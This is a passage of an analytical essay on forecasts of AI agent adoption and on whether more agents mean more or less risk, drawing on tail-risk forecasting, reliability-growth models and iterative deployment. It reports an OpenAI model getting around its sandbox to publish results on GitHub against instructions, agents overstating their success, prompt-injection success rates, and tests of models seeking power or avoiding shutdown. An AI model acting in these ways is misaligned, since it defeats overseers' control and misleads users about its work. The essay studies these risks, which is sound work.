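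In August 2026, a Gartner analyst in Japan was still presenting the company's prediction that over 40% of agentic AI projects will be canceled by the end of 2027, according to DIGITAL X's *エージェント型AIプロジェクトは2027年末までに4割が中止、ガートナーが説く回避策* (2026). If the number of agents multiplies by 2.5 each year, a one-time loss of 40% would delay reaching a billion agents by only about seven months.

Cost and computing capacity could be firmer limits. IDC expects serving all agents' actions to cost over $68 billion a year in 2029, or less than a tenth of a cent per action. It expects the cost per action to be 87% lower by then. If that means lower than in 2025, the total cost would still grow about 230-fold, because the number of actions would grow much faster than the cost of each one fell. IDC also forecasts $1.3 trillion in spending on agentic AI in 2029, and ITdaily's *IDC* notes that such growth would take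 much more computing capacity than data centres have now. A shortage would probably reduce the number of actions before the number of agents, since a company can leave an agent installed and ration its use.

Trust in agents could also fall. In July and August 2026, VentureBeat, a technology news site, asked its readers and panel members whether their companies let agents change live systems after automated checks alone, without human review (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*). Among companies that deploy autonomous agents, the share that already allowed this for some changes or was building towards it within a year fell from 75% to 56%. The share that expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

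A 19-point drop in a month is suspiciously large. The two surveys had different, self-selected respondents, and only about 118 of the 140 people in August worked at companies with autonomous agents. August's larger share of people with the final say over AI purchases (53%, compared with 44% in the earlier survey) doesn't explain the drop, because the figure fell further among them, from 88% to 61%. Opinion among VentureBeat's readers probably did shift, but the size of the shift is uncertain and the surveys can't show why it happened.

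Respondents had reason to be cautious. Of those whose companies test agents before release, 61% had seen at least one agent or other AI feature pass the tests and then cause a failure that reached customers in the past year. Respondents still used automated testing, and use of OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% between the surveys.

The surveys are also better evidence about how closely companies supervise agents than about how many they will use. A company that goes back to requiring human approval can still keep all its agents and add more. Those agents would take fewer actions, because they would have to wait for approval, and the person approving each action would have a chance to catch mistakes. If the shift is real and lasts, it casts more doubt on IDC's forecast of 217 billion actions than on its forecast of a billion agents.

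Companies may also merge agents that do similar jobs. IDC predicts that by 2028, 42% of the world's largest companies will have "rationalized" their whole portfolio of agents and applications. If a company replaced 50 small agents with one large one, it would have fewer agents doing the same work, with the same exposure.

### What could speed it up

IDC's forecast includes many agents that employees make for themselves, and the number of employees partly limits how fast those can multiply. Agents that start other agents have no such limit. Suppose the purchasing agent starts five helper agents for each request, which compare prices, check stock and read reviews at the same time. The company's 3,000 daily instances would become 18,000, with no new employees and still only one deployment.

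Companies are preparing for agents that assign tasks to subagents. Perilli (2026), in the IDC presentation *Preparing for the Agent Economy*, lists this kind of delegation among the things a company needs to do well. Gartner predicts that by 2027 a third of agentic AI systems will combine agents with different skills. Subagents could push the totals far above the forecasts or leave them unchanged, depending on what the forecasters count.

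IDC expects shared standards, including MCP and a similar one for communication between agents, to make it much easier to link standalone agents to tools and to each other.

Governments can also push companies to adopt agents. Yicai Global's *China Enterprise AI Agent Adoption to Surge 135% a Year, IDC Reports* describes a Chinese state plan under which the "penetration" of agent applications should pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Such targets can lead to real use or just to relabelled software. IDC forecasts growth of 135% a year for Chinese companies and 139% worldwide, so it doesn't seem to expect the plan to put China ahead of other countries.

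### What the forecasters sell

In its announcement about enterprise applications, Gartner warned software executives that they had three to six months to settle their agent strategy or risk falling behind, then directed clients to its paid reports. IDC's December article ends with advice for technology vendors, who would gain most from a billion agents. The 1.3 billion figure came from a study that Microsoft paid for and then used to sell a product.

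These interests don't always favour high adoption figures, because warnings also help sell advice. Gartner's prediction that projects will be cancelled comes with guidance on how to avoid cancellation. IDC (2025) expects that by 2030 up to 20% of the thousand largest organisations will have faced lawsuits, large fines and the dismissal of their chief information officers after disruptions from poorly controlled agents. TMTPost's *Gartner 2027十大技术趋势* reports a Gartner prediction that 25% of corporate security breaches in 2028 will trace back to the abuse of AI agents. These last two predictions are the closest to forecasts of risk itself, but neither includes a current figure or a public method, so they add little to the companies' general view that agents will cause problems.

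The growth forecasts are more useful, because later figures can at least disprove them. They are good enough to suggest that the number of agents will grow tens of times over before the decade ends, rather than just double or triple, but not to show whether there will be 400 million agents in 2028 or 1.3 billion.

### Agents, actions or settings

The widely reported forecast of the number of agents is the least useful of these for judging risk, because the number depends on how "agent" is defined and can rise or fall while agents do the same amount of work. A forecast of agents' actions is a closer measure of exposure to risk. It is also more alarming, at an 1,800-fold increase by 2029.

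However, most actions do little harm even if they go wrong. In Anthropic's sample of tool calls, 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, 217 billion actions a day would include about 1.7 billion irreversible ones. The share might fall if agents spread mainly through more coding and catalogue searches. If they spread into payments, contracts and medical work, the share might double, which would add as many irreversible actions as doubling the number of agents.

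The kinds of setting agents work in therefore matter most, since failure rates and stakes both depend on them. Forecasters cover these least. Neither company has published a forecast of how many agents will be able to spend money, work on the open web or act without review.

IDC's expected mix of agent types is the best substitute. Perilli's slides show low-code and standalone agents becoming dominant by 2030. Agents would then work across combinations of systems that differ between companies, rather than inside single applications. Bespoke agents would remain the rarest of the four types, but IDC expects them to handle the most valuable and sensitive work. Because there would be so few of them, a forecast could be badly wrong about bespoke agents and still be nearly right about the total.

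## The view that more agents in more settings mean more risk

One view is that risk will grow simply because agents will take more actions in more kinds of places, even if no agent gets worse at its job. The argument has four premises:

1. Every action carries some chance of failure.
2. Failures too rare to appear in tests will appear once agents act often enough.
3. New settings contain conditions that nobody tested.
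4. Safeguards do not grow as fast as use.

### Who holds each premise

A language model picks its words partly at random, so it may answer a request safely a thousand times and harmfully the next time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five fairly small models that had been trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it complied harmfully with 1.6% of the requests. When it gave 10,000 random answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of them. For the safest model, Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Angell and colleagues write that "even rare unsafe behaviors will inevitably occur at deployment-level scale". All of the requests asked for harmful help, so the experiment doesn't show that the same kind of failure occurs in ordinary tasks,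 such as ordering monitors.

Dorman and Gillman (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, expect that "events completely unobserved during development are likely to become prominent in deployment". *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) gives the example of more than a billion people running agents continuously, where even a one-in-a-billion chance of failure could produce many failures. A billion runs would produce one failure on average, so "many" depends on people running agents repeatedly.

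Lia and Dipta (2026) say in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* that agents should be tested in a world that isn't fully trustworthy, "because real worlds are not, even when no one is attacking them".

Stein warns that once agents build tools for other agents, "tool creation may scale beyond human oversight". In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) make a similar point about regulators, who need technical expertise and investment "that governments currently struggle to deliver". They also note that the EU has delayed its obligations for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

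### The chance of at least one failure

Suppose each action fails with probability p, independently of the others. One action then succeeds with probability 1 − p, and n actions all succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

The average number of failures is n × p. If this is well below one, it nearly equals the chance of at least one failure. If it is large, a failure is almost certain, so the average is more informative. With a million requests a day and a one-in-a-million chance of failure on each, the average is one failure a day, and the chance of at least one on a given day is about 63%.

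The table applies this to a failure that happens once in 10 million actions.

| Number of actions | Average number of failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (a large test) | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 million | 0.1 | 10% |
| 10 million | 1 | 63% |
| 120 million (a day in 2025, from IDC's figures) | 12 | Over 99.99% |
| 217 billion (a day in 2029, IDC's forecast) | 21,700 | Almost 100% |

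A test of 100,000 actions would miss this failure 99 times out of 100, yet agents would still produce it about 21,700 times a day in 2029. Most of these failures might be minor. In Anthropic's sample of tool calls, 0.8% of actions were irreversible. If that share held for all agent actions, and the failure were equally common among reversible and irreversible ones, about 170 of the daily failures could not be undone.

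The same arithmetic applies within a session. If each of 20 tool calls has an independent 1% chance of going wrong, about 18% of sessions will contain at least one failure. In practice, the calls aren't independent, because one mistake can make the next more likely. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes how errors compound over long tasks.

The average number of failures stays at n × p even if failures are not independent, as when agents that share a model fail together. Failures that bunch together this way leave more days without any failure, but more failures on the days when they occur.

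The assumption that every action has the same p can be badly wrong. VentureBeat reported that a single prompt injection attempt against Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model worked through a graphical interface without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the chance of at least one success had reached 78.6%. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the attacker would have passed that figure after only eight attempts. Presumably some combinations of attack and task work easily and others hardly ever do, so repeating one that rarely works adds little risk. An agent's thousandth run of a familiar job may likewise add less risk than its first run of a new one.

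### How to forecast a failure nobody has seen

Developers can't run billions of tests, so they have to estimate how often rare failures will occur from far fewer tests. Jones, Tong and colleagues, working mostly at Anthropic, developed a method for this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025).

The method starts with a question's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a model gives a dangerous answer to it. If a model gives a dangerous answer in three out of 10,000 attempts at the same question, the elicitation probability is 0.03%. A test that asks the question once will almost certainly record a pass and miss this risk.

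Much of the total risk often comes from the few questions with the highest elicitation probabilities. Suppose 999 questions each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous answer and one question has a 5% chance. If users ask all 1,000 once, the chance of at least one dangerous answer is about 5.1%, nearly all of it from that one question. But Jones and colleagues also found cases where many small probabilities added up to a high total risk and no single question stood out.

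The highest elicitation probability tends to rise as people ask more questions, because a larger set is more likely to include a question with a high one. The forecast assumes that this rise follows a regular pattern. For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 questions, the top one in 100 have an elicitation probability of at least 10^-4, and the top one in 1,000 reaches 10^-3. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If it shrinks by another quarter each time the number of questions grows tenfold, it will be 2.25 for the top one in 10,000 and about 1.69 for the top one in 100,000. The worst of 100,000 questions should then have an elicitation probability of about 2%, roughly 20 times that of the worst question in the test.

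Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p). When they plot the highest scores against the logarithm of how rare they are, this pattern becomes a straight line. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger numbers of questions.

Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small values, offers some support for the straight line. The largest values from many different distributions follow one of three standard shapes. One of them, the Gumbel distribution, has a straight tail on this scale. Jones and colleagues have a weaker reason for expecting the Gumbel shape in particular, which is an analogy with how a model's errors shrink as its training grows. The main evidence for the line is therefore that it fits the data.

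They tested the method on questions about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological hazards, using a model to write 100,000 questions for each. When they used 900 questions to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the test sizes and models they tried. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time. To save computing, most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular dangerous sentence rather than of any dangerous answer.

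In an experiment closer to agent deployments, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 sets of instructions that gave a model different personalities and jobs, such as sales or medical assistant. They used multiple-choice questions to see whether the model would seek power, avoid being switched off or copy itself elsewhere. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of only about 1.15, or 1.5 where no instructions in the test had made the model favour the misaligned answer. However, a model with tools may not act the way it answers multiple-choice questions.

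The models in these experiments, such as Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024. The forecasts also covered at most a thousandfold increase, while going from 100,000 test actions to 217 billion real ones is more than a two-millionfold increase. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to continue that far but could not check.

Their most important assumption is that test questions and real questions come from the same distribution, meaning the same kinds of questions in the same proportions. If the purchasing company tests its agent on orders from a tidy catalogue, it can use the line to estimate the worst of a million similar orders. Once employees send the agent to an open marketplace, the old scores may be of little use for estimating the new risks. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that "users may deploy models in new settings based on current capabilities".

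### Later tests of the forecast

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the forecast on newer models, using prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of real users' chatbot conversations. They measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one case, which they chose to illustrate a large error, the forecast was about 60 times too low.

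The test and deployment prompts in this experiment were random samples from the same collection, so the forecast failed even without a change of setting. One possible reason is that the larger deployment sample contained rare kinds of prompt that the test sample had missed. Schwarzer and Niekum give the example of a dangerous prompt that appears once in 100 million. A test of a million prompts would probably contain none, while a deployment of ten billion would contain about 100. If the model's scores on common prompts reveal little about its scores on that rare kind, no forecaster can predict the rare scores from the common ones alone.

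Forecasts are less accurate when the setting changes. In another experiment, attackers tried to get a small model to reveal a password, and Schwarzer and Niekum drew the test prompts only from the mildest kind of attack and the deployment prompts from the others. The squared error of the forecast more than quadrupled. They also proved that two distributions can be very close by common statistical measures and still differ by any amount in their worst cases, if the deployment is large enough. A test that closely resembles ordinary use can therefore predict the rarest failures poorly.

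A partial remedy is to train the model itself so that its worst scores follow the line. This cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings, but the experiments trained only small models, and the training needs examples of the rare cases.

Angell and colleagues improved a different part of the method. They steer a model towards harmful answers, sample from this altered version, and weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. They can then estimate a one-in-10,000 chance of any harmful answer from just 500 samples, and no longer need to rely on one particular sentence.

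They also had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to trick anyone, and the estimated chance of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. In one example, the Phi-4 model's chance rose from about five in a trillion, which is far too small to check by direct sampling, to 1.5 in a thousand, which sampling could check. If rewording can have this much effect, a test with one wording per task could miss a great deal even in a familiar setting.

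Testing on real traffic avoids some of these problems. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company replays old conversations with a new model before release. The company used this method to estimate how often 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour would occur, and the estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.5. Imperfections in the simulation caused more of the error than changes in what users asked for did, which suggests that new uses of ChatGPT did not make its common failures much harder to predict.

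The method is much weaker for rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. If the same limit applied to agents' actions, a failure just below it could happen about a million times a day at the volume of actions IDC forecasts for 2029. OpenAI also warns that past traffic may not match use after a major product change or the release of a new tool.

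### Number and variety have different effects

If agents take ten times as many actions in the same settings, the expected number of failures rises tenfold, but the failure rate stays the same. A company can measure that rate in existing use and prepare for the larger total.

Variety changes the failure rate itself. If agents take n₁ actions in a setting with failure rate p₁, n₂ in one with rate p₂ and so on, the average number of failures is n₁p₁ + n₂p₂ + …, and the chance of at least one, if failures are independent, is

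1 − (1 − p₁)^n₁ × (1 − p₂)^n₂ × ….

Suppose companies use a purchasing agent to place a million orders from tidy catalogues, and one order in 10,000 fails, which makes about 100 failures. If they move 1% of the orders to open marketplaces, where one in 100 fails, the total roughly doubles to 199. Doubling the number of catalogue orders would have almost the same effect. Moving orders to a safer setting would reduce failures, so variety raises risk only if the new settings are less safe than the old ones.

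Lia and Dipta measured what difference surroundings make. They took 618 tasks in a set of nine simulated apps, kept the user's instruction and the correct result the same, and added up to four hazards:

- Someone other than the user asks for a change that only the user should make.
- Text in a record tells the agent to do something unrelated.
- Something the agent reads calls for a change in an app the task doesn't involve.
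- The agent tries to save something and gets an error that doesn't show whether the save went through.

In one task, the user asks to change a payment app's password to a specific new one, and a contact emails to suggest a different password. Across 16 models, the average pass rate fell from 69.5% without hazards like this email to 31.3% with all of them. Pass rates fell most for the best models. Claude Fable 5.1, one of Anthropic's strongest, fell from 96.6% to 56.0%, so its failure rate rose 13-fold. Models also overstated their success more often, in 61.4% of runs, up from 27.4%, so users would often have received a false report as well as a bad result.

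The experiment doesn't show how often real agents meet these hazards. Lia and Dipta put them where the agent would encounter them, and in most scenarios told it to read the user's messages. If only one task in 100 contained all the hazards, Claude Fable 5.1's overall failure rate would rise from 3.4% to 3.8%. That low average would hide the model's 44% failure rate on those tasks.

Attack success also depends on the setting. The interface attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 17.8% of single attempts, but all 200 attempts at the corresponding attacks in a constrained coding environment failed. A developer who tested only the coding agent would have seen no sign of the problem.

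A less controlled example comes from outside the laboratory. Anthropic improved an agent that ran a vending machine in its offices, then tried the same system at the Wall Street Journal. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, it lost more than $1,000 there, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. One trial can't show how much of this was bad luck, but the agent was doing nearly the same job for different customers.

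New settings don't necessarily bring new kinds of failure. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted 695 reported incidents into 12 kinds of breakdown between people and agents. All 12 occurred both when people were involved at every step and when agents mostly worked alone. The difference was in how far the harm spread and whether anyone could stop or undo it. Incident reports can't show how often each kind happens, but they suggest that developers can prepare for some failures before seeing a particular setting.

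The evidence that agents are working in more varied settings is also weaker than the evidence that their numbers are growing. The share of downloads going to tools for unconstrained environments has grown only modestly, so the number of actions agents take has probably grown much faster than the variety of settings they act in.

### Which safeguards can keep up

The claim that safeguards lag behind use is most convincing for human review. If agents take 1,800 times as many actions, as IDC forecasts for 2025 to 2029, companies will not hire 1,800 times as many reviewers. They would have to review a smaller share of actions or rely on software to choose which ones people see.

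A safeguard built into a model can spread as fast as the model does. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that attacks on Anthropic's Opus 5 in a browser failed in all 129 test scenarios. In a separate test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Every deployment that switches to the new model gets this protection without hiring reviewers. Spending limits built into a payment tool also work equally well however many orders it handles.

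These results count against the idea that safeguards always fall behind, but they don't rule out rare failures. Even if attacks truly succeeded around 2% of the time, a test of 129 scenarios could still record no successes. After another agent withstood about 6,000 attacks, Willison (2026) wrote that this "provides no guarantees" against a more sophisticated attacker, and still advised against using agents where an attack could cause irreversible damage.

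### More harm in total, less harm per action

Critics of this view can accept that total harm will rise and still argue that agents are becoming safer. If agents take ten times as many actions but fail a fifth as often, and the average failure is as harmful as before, total harm doubles while harm per action falls by 80%.

For everyday risk, harm per action is usually a better measure than total harm. A company whose agent handles ten times as many orders with twice as many mistakes gets far more useful work for each mistake, and it can usually correct or refund a bad order. Its employees also made mistakes when they placed the orders themselves. Total harm still matters to people who are harmed without benefiting, such as a supplier dealing with twice as many unwanted orders.

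For catastrophic risk, the total number of failures matters more than the failure rate, because one disaster may be enough and no number of successful orders can make up for it. Suppose, for illustration, that one in a trillion irreversible actions caused a disaster. Nobody knows the real rate. With the roughly 1.7 billion irreversible actions a day that IDC's forecast could imply, the chance of at least one disaster in a year would be about 47%. If the failure rate fell to a fifth of that but the number of actions grew tenfold, the chance would rise to about 72%.

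Anthropic's assessments show how risk can rise even as a model's behaviour improves. In April 2026, Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model so far, but also as more capable and used more autonomously than any before it. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* quotes the company's judgement that the model "likely poses the greatest alignment-related risk" of any it had released. Anthropic compared the model to an expert mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes climbers to more dangerous places. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that by August the company had raised its broad estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents.

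Developers would have to cut the failure rate 1,800-fold to keep total failures level while actions grew 1,800-fold. The improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 in Gray Swan's test was a little under threefold, so a cut that large would take eight improvements of that size. That test covers only one kind of attack, and other failure rates may fall faster or slower.

The first premise is also much less convincing for catastrophes than for ordinary mistakes. Any purchasing agent can order the wrong monitor, but an agent that can only read a catalogue has practically no way to cause a disaster, however many searches it runs. For catastrophic risk, n should therefore count only the actions that could lead to a catastrophe.

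## The view that wide use makes agents safer

Supporters of broad, gradual deployment expect the failure rate to fall as people use agents more. They think most early mistakes will be small, developers will fix the causes, and users and institutions will adjust. If developers instead kept agents in the laboratory until they were very capable, people would face the first serious failures with no practice in handling them.

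OpenAI has long made this case. Its early statement on artificial general intelligence (AGI), *Planning for AGI and beyond*, proposed deploying weaker versions of the technology first, to avoid situations with only "one shot to get it right". Under this policy, which the company calls iterative deployment, it releases systems in steps and uses what it learns from each to make the next one safer.

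### How OpenAI's position has changed

The policy depends on the belief, set out in OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, that AI progresses continuously. If it does, each system resembles the last one, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". If AI could instead leap from toy problems to transforming the world, developers would learn little from today's systems about what came next.

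OpenAI cited GPT-2, a text generator it initially withheld for fear of misuse, as an example of its older, more cautious outlook. Miles Brundage, the company's former policy lead, objected that it had released GPT-2 in stages "with lessons shared at each step" (Fortune, 2025), which he considered iterative deployment already. "Iterative deployment" can therefore mean either waiting for results before each new step or releasing quickly and correcting mistakes afterwards.

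OpenAI moved towards the more cautious version of this view after the summer of 2026, when its models attacked real systems during tests. Its *Path to Astra*, about a model it was preparing to release, notes that the risk of unauthorised actions applies during internal development as well as after release. The company's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning is training in which a model learns from rewards for its results. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described three stages: research in sandboxes, closely monitored internal use, and external deployment.

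Later that month, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people" in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that labs would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability. OpenAI had earlier described the steady pace of progress as a lucky advantage for safety, but now wants labs to agree to control the pace.

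### How experience could lower risk

Early failures tend to be small because people usually give a new agent small jobs, and each failure shows developers something to fix. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives the most detailed example. The company allowed limited internal use of a model that can work alone for very long periods, and the model misbehaved in ways that existing tests had not captured. In one case, it had instructions to post its results only to an internal chat, but it got around its sandbox and published them on GitHub.

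OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. It found that its models were worse at retaining instructions during long runs, so it trained the model to retain them. It also added a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session, because steps that look acceptable individually can add up to something nobody would approve. When OpenAI replayed some situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. Several weeks after restoring limited access, it reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

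This is good evidence that limited use can reveal failures that tests miss. It is weaker evidence that the repairs will last, because OpenAI assessed its own work on a small set of situations it already knew about.

Agents also have an advantage over human staff because one fix to a shared model or product can reach every deployment. Suppose a purchasing agent has a fault that appears once in 10 million tool calls. A company that makes 60,000 calls a day would encounter it about once every five and a half months. If 2,000 such companies use the same product, together they would encounter it about 12 times a day, and the vendor could fix it for all of them. But companies that keep an older version or run their own copy of the model get the fix only if they install it.

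Users learn too. Someone who has used a purchasing agent for months may let it compare prices freely but watch closely when it enters a delivery address. This fits Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve fewer actions one by one but interrupt more often.

Organisations can widen an agent's autonomy as evidence grows that its controls work. A company might begin with draft orders that a manager signs, then let the agent place small orders alone. The manager's rejections during the first stage let the company measure the agent's failure rate with little harm. Model developers take similar steps. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic release some models to selected partners first. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI chose to restrict Astra's advanced hacking abilities.

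A short clean record proves little, though. If an agent makes no mistakes in n orders, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 300 clean orders, that limit is 1%. A company that places 3,000 orders a day would reach 300 in a tenth of a day, and could then make up to 30 bad orders a day. Ten clean days would lower the limit to one in 10,000, or about one bad order every three days.

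### Whether institutions will have time to adapt

The last mechanism is that laws, professions and organisations adapt as agents spread. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives reasons to expect that there will be enough time for this. They call AI "normal" because they think it resembles electricity or the internet, which were transformative, more than a separate, superintelligent species. They argue that safety concerns slow adoption in high-stakes fields. If this holds for agents, a model able to handle medical prescriptions will not start doing so in every hospital at once, and failures in less dangerous work will have time to surface first.

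OpenAI's agents gained users very quickly in 2026, but most published action tools support medium-stakes work, so the evidence so far is compatible with slow adoption where mistakes are most dangerous. The rapid growth in payment tools is the main reason to doubt that adoption there is slow.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on AI progress. They don't want to preserve every delay. They ask whether drug testing could become faster, and they criticise resistance to self-driving cars, which they describe as safer than human drivers.

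They also don't expect institutions to adapt without effort. They call for serious reforms and consider resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence against AI risks. Their position therefore supports the claim that people will have time to adapt, but not that they will use it well. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* makes a similar assumption about government. It asks governments to introduce safeguards now and strengthen the rules as they learn, which works only if they can revise rules about as fast as agents change.

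### Reliability growth

Engineers use the term reliability growth for the improvement in a product as its makers find and remove faults. A simple model shows why the failure rate falls quickly at first. Suppose fault i causes a failure with probability λᵢ on each action, and the developer removes it completely after the first failure. The chance that the fault is still there after n actions is (1 − λᵢ)^n, so the expected failure rate at that point is

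Σ λᵢ(1 − λᵢ)^n.

For example, imagine an agent with three faults, which cause failures once in 1,000 actions, once in 100,000 and once in 10 million.

| Actions so far | Expected failure rate | What probably remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 990 | All three faults |
| 10,000 | 1 in 109,000 | The two rarer faults |
| 1 million | 1 in 11 million | The rarest fault |

The common fault disappears first because it shows up first. After that, cutting the failure rate by another factor of 100 takes 100 times as much experience. Even after a million actions, there is a 90% chance that the rarest fault remains.

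Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, apply the same idea to AI. A repair may mean retraining a model or tightening its permissions, and engineers can measure experience in miles, hours of work or tool calls. They tested whether driverless cars became more reliable, using 479 disengagements (when a car leaves autonomous mode) from road tests in California between December 2017 and November 2019. Their model estimates how the number of disengagements per mile changed each month.

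The disengagement rate fell clearly at Cruise and Pony AI, but not at Zoox. Waymo's appeared to fall by about 2% a month, but its disengagements were bunched together more than chance would explain. After Pan, Hong and Xie allowed for that, the data were compatible with anything from a 5% monthly fall to a 1% rise. The data cover disengagements rather than crashes, and only the early years of testing, so the study provides little evidence about how safe these cars are today. It does show that more use does not guarantee a measurable improvement, and that checking for one requires a record of the miles driven.

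### When total failures fall

Suppose a purchasing agent places 1,000 orders a day and makes errors in one in 100, or 10 a day. Use then grows tenfold, to 10,000 orders a day, while repairs cut the error rate fivefold, to one in 500. The agent is more reliable per order, but it now makes 20 errors a day. Developers would have to cut the rate to one in 1,000 to get back to 10.

If use grows by a factor of g and the failure rate falls by a factor of k, the number of failures changes by a factor of g/k. Total failures fall only if k is greater than g, so reliability has to improve faster than use grows.

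That condition is hard to meet. In the three-fault example, the failure rate fell only about as fast as experience accumulated, even though the developer repaired every fault perfectly after one failure. If daily use grew at the same pace, failures per day would stay roughly level. If each tenfold rise in use cut the failure rate only fivefold, the 1,800-fold growth in actions that IDC forecasts for 2025 to 2029 would cut the rate about 190-fold, but there would still be nearly ten times as many failures.

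Defenders can answer that harm depends on the failures nobody catches in time. If people and software catch 60% of the original 10 mistakes, four get through, but if better controls catch 90% of the later 20, only two do. Harm would fall by half even though failures double, as long as the average uncaught mistake is no more serious than before. Most of this improvement would have to come from software, since human review can't keep pace.

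### Failures that teach too little or cost too much

Developers can learn from a failure only if someone notices it and can work out the cause. Ordinary software often stops with an error message at the point of failure. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) explains that an agent can instead fail silently, and that a bad decision may have no visible effect until many steps later. An agent's behaviour is also partly random, so if a failure happens once in 1,000 runs, a developer would need about 3,000 runs without the failure to be reasonably sure that they had fixed it.

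Defenders of this view reply that agents can leave unusually good records. Huo and colleagues recommend storing the full sequence of an agent's reasoning, tool calls and results, because many failures appear only in that record. Developers can turn a recorded failure into a test and run it thousands of times, which they can't do with a human employee's mistake. But Huo and colleagues report that current testing tools offer limited support for replaying failures, and that observability platforms, which show these records, are poorly connected to the tests developers run routinely.

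Wide use also makes agents safer only if their failures are survivable. In the three-fault model, the developer repairs a fault only after it has caused a failure, which is too late if that failure is a catastrophe. Pan, Hong and Xie describe the severity of agents' failures as heavy-tailed, meaning that most are harmless but a few are catastrophic. Developers may therefore learn little about the worst failures from a long record of small ones. Even a minor failure can be irreversible. OpenAI quickly closed its model's unauthorised GitHub post, but others had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries in the same public contest cited it.

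Gradual deployment partly addresses this problem, since the first failures can happen where they do the least damage. OpenAI says that it may restrict riskier models to constrained environments or trusted users, or release only the tools that a model develops. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI had switched off its production safeguards for testing when the July break-in at the AI company Hugging Face happened, and it believes from later tests that they would have prevented the incident. If so, that is evidence that the safeguards work, but it came from an incident that harmed another company.

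Finally, the view depends on future failures resembling past ones. OpenAI's earlier models usually stopped when they reached the limits of their sandbox, which made the sandbox look secure, but its new long-running model kept trying for an hour and found a weakness. OpenAI calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive". It also says that safety arguments are harder to make rigorous for AI than for aviation or nuclear power, partly because each level of capability brings new complexity.

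Defenders of this view can point out that some failures recur. Wang and colleagues found the same kinds of breakdown whether or not people were closely involved, so lessons from supervised agents should often carry over to autonomous ones. This is more reassuring about familiar mistakes than about risks from abilities that earlier models lacked.

### When an update brings new faults

The simple model of reliability growth assumes that the product stays the same apart from repairs, but developers regularly replace the model behind an agent. Suppose the agent in the earlier example has reached a failure rate of one in 11 million actions, and an update adds one new fault that appears once in 100,000 actions. The failure rate rises about 110-fold, to roughly one in 99,000. A shared update also spreads the new fault as widely as the repairs.

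An agent can change even when its model stays the same. Pan, Hong and Xie warn that evidence of reliability may no longer hold after a change to a prompt, tool or workflow, and recommend retesting whatever the change affects. Users' experience can also go out of date. Someone who has learned that an agent stops at obstacles may monitor a more persistent version too little.

Careful developers can reduce this risk by running every past failure as a test on the new version, releasing the update to a few deployments first and returning to the old version if failures rise. Pan, Hong and Xie suggest recording the version alongside each failure so that engineers can compare performance before and after a change. Little public data of this kind exists for agents, so it is hard to say whether updates usually remove more danger than they add.

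### Many settings, little experience of each

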